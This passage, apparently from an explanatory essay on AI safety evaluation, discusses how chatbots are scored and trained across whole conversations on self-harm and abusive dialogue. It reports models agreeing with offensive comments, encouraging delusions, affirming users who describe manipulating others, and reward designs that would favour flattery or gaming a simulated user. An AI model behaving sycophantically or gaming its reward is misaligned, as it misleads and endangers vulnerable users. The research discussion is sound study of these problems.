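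OpenAI's figures for long conversations look better, partly because OpenAI scores each reply rather than each conversation. Its August system card for *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports the share of replies that complied with policy in a test with simulated users. On self-harm, this share fell from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If failures were independent and each conversation had ten replies, the share of conversations without any failure would fall from about 71% to 35%. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, so the true shares are likely higher, but scores per reply are still not comparable to scores per conversation.

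OpenAI calls the fall statistically significant, but it found no increase in undesired replies when it tried the model on real users. It released the model while continuing to investigate the difference. Both results may be right, because the simulated users are deliberately difficult and live traffic contains so few relevant messages that a change could easily go unnoticed.

Another kind of test gives the model a conversation history written by other models. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI mostly used very long conversations in which earlier replies came from past models and already contained undesired behaviour. This tests whether a model can recover after a bad start. A model that recovers poorly might still be safe in practice if it seldom behaves badly in the first place, and simulated conversations are needed to measure how often it does.

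### Independent tests

Each company wrote its own tests and grading rules for the results above, and outside researchers can't repeat most of the tests. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test, published in *Psychiatric Services* as *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*. Thirteen clinical experts rated 30 questions about suicide by how much risk a direct answer would carry. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times.

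ChatGPT and Claude always answered very-low-risk questions directly and never directly answered very-high-risk ones. For questions between those extremes, the chatbots' responses didn't meaningfully follow the experts' risk ratings. Gemini was much less likely than the other two to answer directly at all, so it looks safest if only dangerous answers are counted, but least useful to people who needed information. The test used single questions and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly, so it doesn't measure how well any of them would support a person over a long conversation.

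Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) compared models' responses with guidance for therapists in *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers*, a peer-reviewed conference paper. They found that models sometimes encouraged users' delusions, and they suggest that a tendency to agree with the user is responsible. Both studies tested models that their makers have since replaced, and the newer system cards are not a substitute for outside researchers repeating the studies.

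### Abuse that depends on the previous turn

The tendency to agree is also the main difficulty with abusive dialogue. "Yes, they are" is harmless as an answer to "Are the shops open?" but abusive as a reply to a racial slur, even though it contains no offensive word. Conversely, someone who objects to a slur may have to quote it.

The important feature of a reply is its stance, meaning whether it agrees with the earlier speaker, disagrees or does neither. Suppose a user writes "Those people are vermin", and a model has four possible replies. A toxicity detector flags any reply that contains abusive words, even quoted ones. A scorer that also reads the user's message flags agreement and new insults. The table gives the optimum under each reward with β = 0.5.

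| Reply | Original model | Toxicity of the reply alone | Reply judged with its context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, they are." | 30% | 40.5% | 6.2% |
| "Calling people vermin is how massacres start." | 20% | 3.7% | 30.6% |
| "Anyway, did you watch the match?" | 40% | 54.0% | 61.1% |
| "Shut up, you moron." | 10% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The toxicity reward makes the model agree with the abuse more often and almost never object, even though its measured toxicity would fall from 30% to 5.5%. Adding context corrects both errors, but the most common reply is then a change of subject, because a binary reward gives that the same score as an objection. Changing the subject after a slur may do little harm in a private chat, but in a group conversation it could look like consent.

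### Models that go along with the speaker

*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured how often people and dialogue models agree with offensive comments. Mark Riedl, a co-author, had also worked on the GPT-2 norm experiments. The team collected 2,000 Reddit discussions, added replies from dialogue models, and had crowd workers label offensiveness and stance. Of the human replies to toxic comments, 42% agreed with the comment, compared with 13% of replies to safe comments. People who are disgusted by a comment may not reply, so these figures don't mean that 42% of readers agreed. A model trained on such replies still learns the pattern. DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations, was about twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

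The researchers then trained models to generate replies with a chosen stance or level of offensiveness. The best version agreed with offensive comments 19% less often and produced 29% fewer offensive replies. Their stance classifier would have made a poor reward because its macro-F1 was only 0.53. Macro-F1 averages a classifier's scores across the labels, and a perfect classifier gets 1. The same kind of classifier reached 0.71 at detecting offensive comments. Stance is harder to learn from a small dataset than offensiveness because stance depends on how two texts relate.

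*ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) offers examples of what a model can write instead of agreeing with a problematic message. GPT-3 helped write the problematic side of each conversation, and crowd workers wrote replies that object constructively and refer to a rule of thumb, such as not mocking people for their illness. The labels also separate conversations that need caution from those where a person needs to intervene, for instance because someone is in danger. A dialogue model trained on the collection gave more socially acceptable replies than other models of the time. But the collection has about 58,000 conversations, more than 100 times the number of labelled science-fiction sentences in the norm experiments.

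Current chatbots seldom endorse a slur outright, and research has moved to milder forms of agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. Such affirmation is more closely related to norms than toxicity is. A toxicity detector would not flag a user who describes mistreating a partner in civil language, or a chatbot that replies, "You did what you had to do."

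The 2026 system cards also contain some evidence on hateful speech. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.2% on OpenAI's difficult prompts about hate and its predecessor scored 96.5%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The score measures only whether a reply breaks policy, so a reply that changes the subject passes. Anthropic's reviewers looked at the content of replies and found that Claude Opus 5 answered extremist claims with relevant law or research more often than its predecessor did, but they give no rate. In the September tests, Claude Fable 5.1 was slightly more willing than the earlier Claude Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user framed the request as an academic or historical exercise. Such a request may be legitimate, so the character's stance and the model's stance need separate labels, as they do for a novel with a murderous narrator.

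### Rewarding a whole conversation

If a reply's value depends on what came before and affects what comes after, the obvious remedy is to reward the conversation. Let yₜ be the model's reply at turn t, hₜ everything written before it, and R a score for the whole conversation. The policy gradient is then the average over many conversations of

(R − b) × Σ ∇log π(yₜ | hₜ)

where the sum runs over the model's replies and b is the baseline. The user's messages don't appear in the sum because the model doesn't write them, although its replies influence them.

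The score R needs a rule for combining good and bad replies. Suppose a conversation has nine good replies and one dangerous one. Averaging the replies' scores gives it 0.9, while taking the lowest gives it 0, the same as a conversation in which every reply is dangerous. The minimum seems better for self-harm, because nine kind replies don't make up for one that encourages it. But early in training, when most conversations contain some mistake, the minimum would give nearly all of them the same score, and the model would learn little.

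Scoring a conversation by how the user feels at the end would reward flattery, although it needs only one judgement. A user who hears that their ex-partner deserved the abuse may leave happier than one who hears an objection.

Whatever the rule, the formula applies the same number to every reply. Suppose a conversation has four replies, the third agrees with the user that nobody would notice their absence, and R is 0. With a baseline of 0.7, training makes all four replies less likely by the same weight, including a kind first message. A critic can divide the blame. If V(hₜ) is its estimate of the final score before reply t, that reply gets the weight

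A(t) = V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

and R takes the place of the next estimate after the last reply. If the estimates are 0.7, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.2, the weights are +0.05, +0.05, −0.6 and −0.2. They add up to −0.7, the same as R minus the starting estimate, but most of the penalty now falls on the third reply.

This works only if the critic is good, and a critic for conversations has much more to learn than SENSEI's critic, which estimated the value of words within a short text. The method can also penalize a reply for something it didn't cause. The history hₜ₊₁ includes the user's next message, so if a user reveals a crisis that they had planned to mention anyway, the estimate falls and the method penalizes the reply before it. This should average out over many conversations, but with few, it could teach the model to avoid the questions that lead people to disclose a risk. Estimating the value before the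 user answers would reduce the problem.

Another way to assign credit is to go back to one point in the conversation, sample several replies, and play each out to the end with a simulated user. Comparing the final scores shows which reply was better, much as GRPO compares several continuations of one prompt. For a ten-turn conversation with four alternatives at every turn, the model has to generate 220 replies instead of ten. The result also depends on how the simulated user behaves. If it always calms down after receiving a helpline number, the model will learn to give the number and stop responding to what the user says.

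People can instead label each reply, which removes most of the guesswork about which replies deserve credit. For self-harm, the label should record whether the reply was safe given everything before it. Annotators should also mark the first turn at which a careful reader would have recognised the risk, because otherwise training could penalise a model for failing to react to a danger nobody could yet have seen. For abusive dialogue, each reply needs a label for its stance as well as one for its wording. An annotator then has to read the whole conversation. The science-fiction set had 445 sentences, whereas 445 ten-turn conversations would contain 4,450 replies to judge.

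Even that many labels would cover few of the paths a conversation can take. If a user can respond in only three ways at each of ten turns, such as opening up, withdrawing or becoming hostile, there are 59,049 possible sequences, and the 445 labelled conversations could include fewer than 1% of them. A scorer doesn't need an example of each, since many are similar. But the 4,450 labelled replies come from only 445 conversations, so they provide much less information than 4,450 independent examples would. Training also changes which paths occur, because a model that has learned to ask about suicidal thoughts will receive answers that rarely appeared in the old conversations. The scorer then has little basis for judging the model's next reply.

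When only a few labels can be collected, it would make sense to collect them near the turns where conversations go wrong. For example, if the model failed at the seventh turn, researchers could keep the first six and sample several new replies for people to compare. Annotators would then read each history only once to make several judgements about a difficult decision. Researchers would still need some complete conversations from the newly trained model, because it may handle the old failure points well but fail elsewhere.
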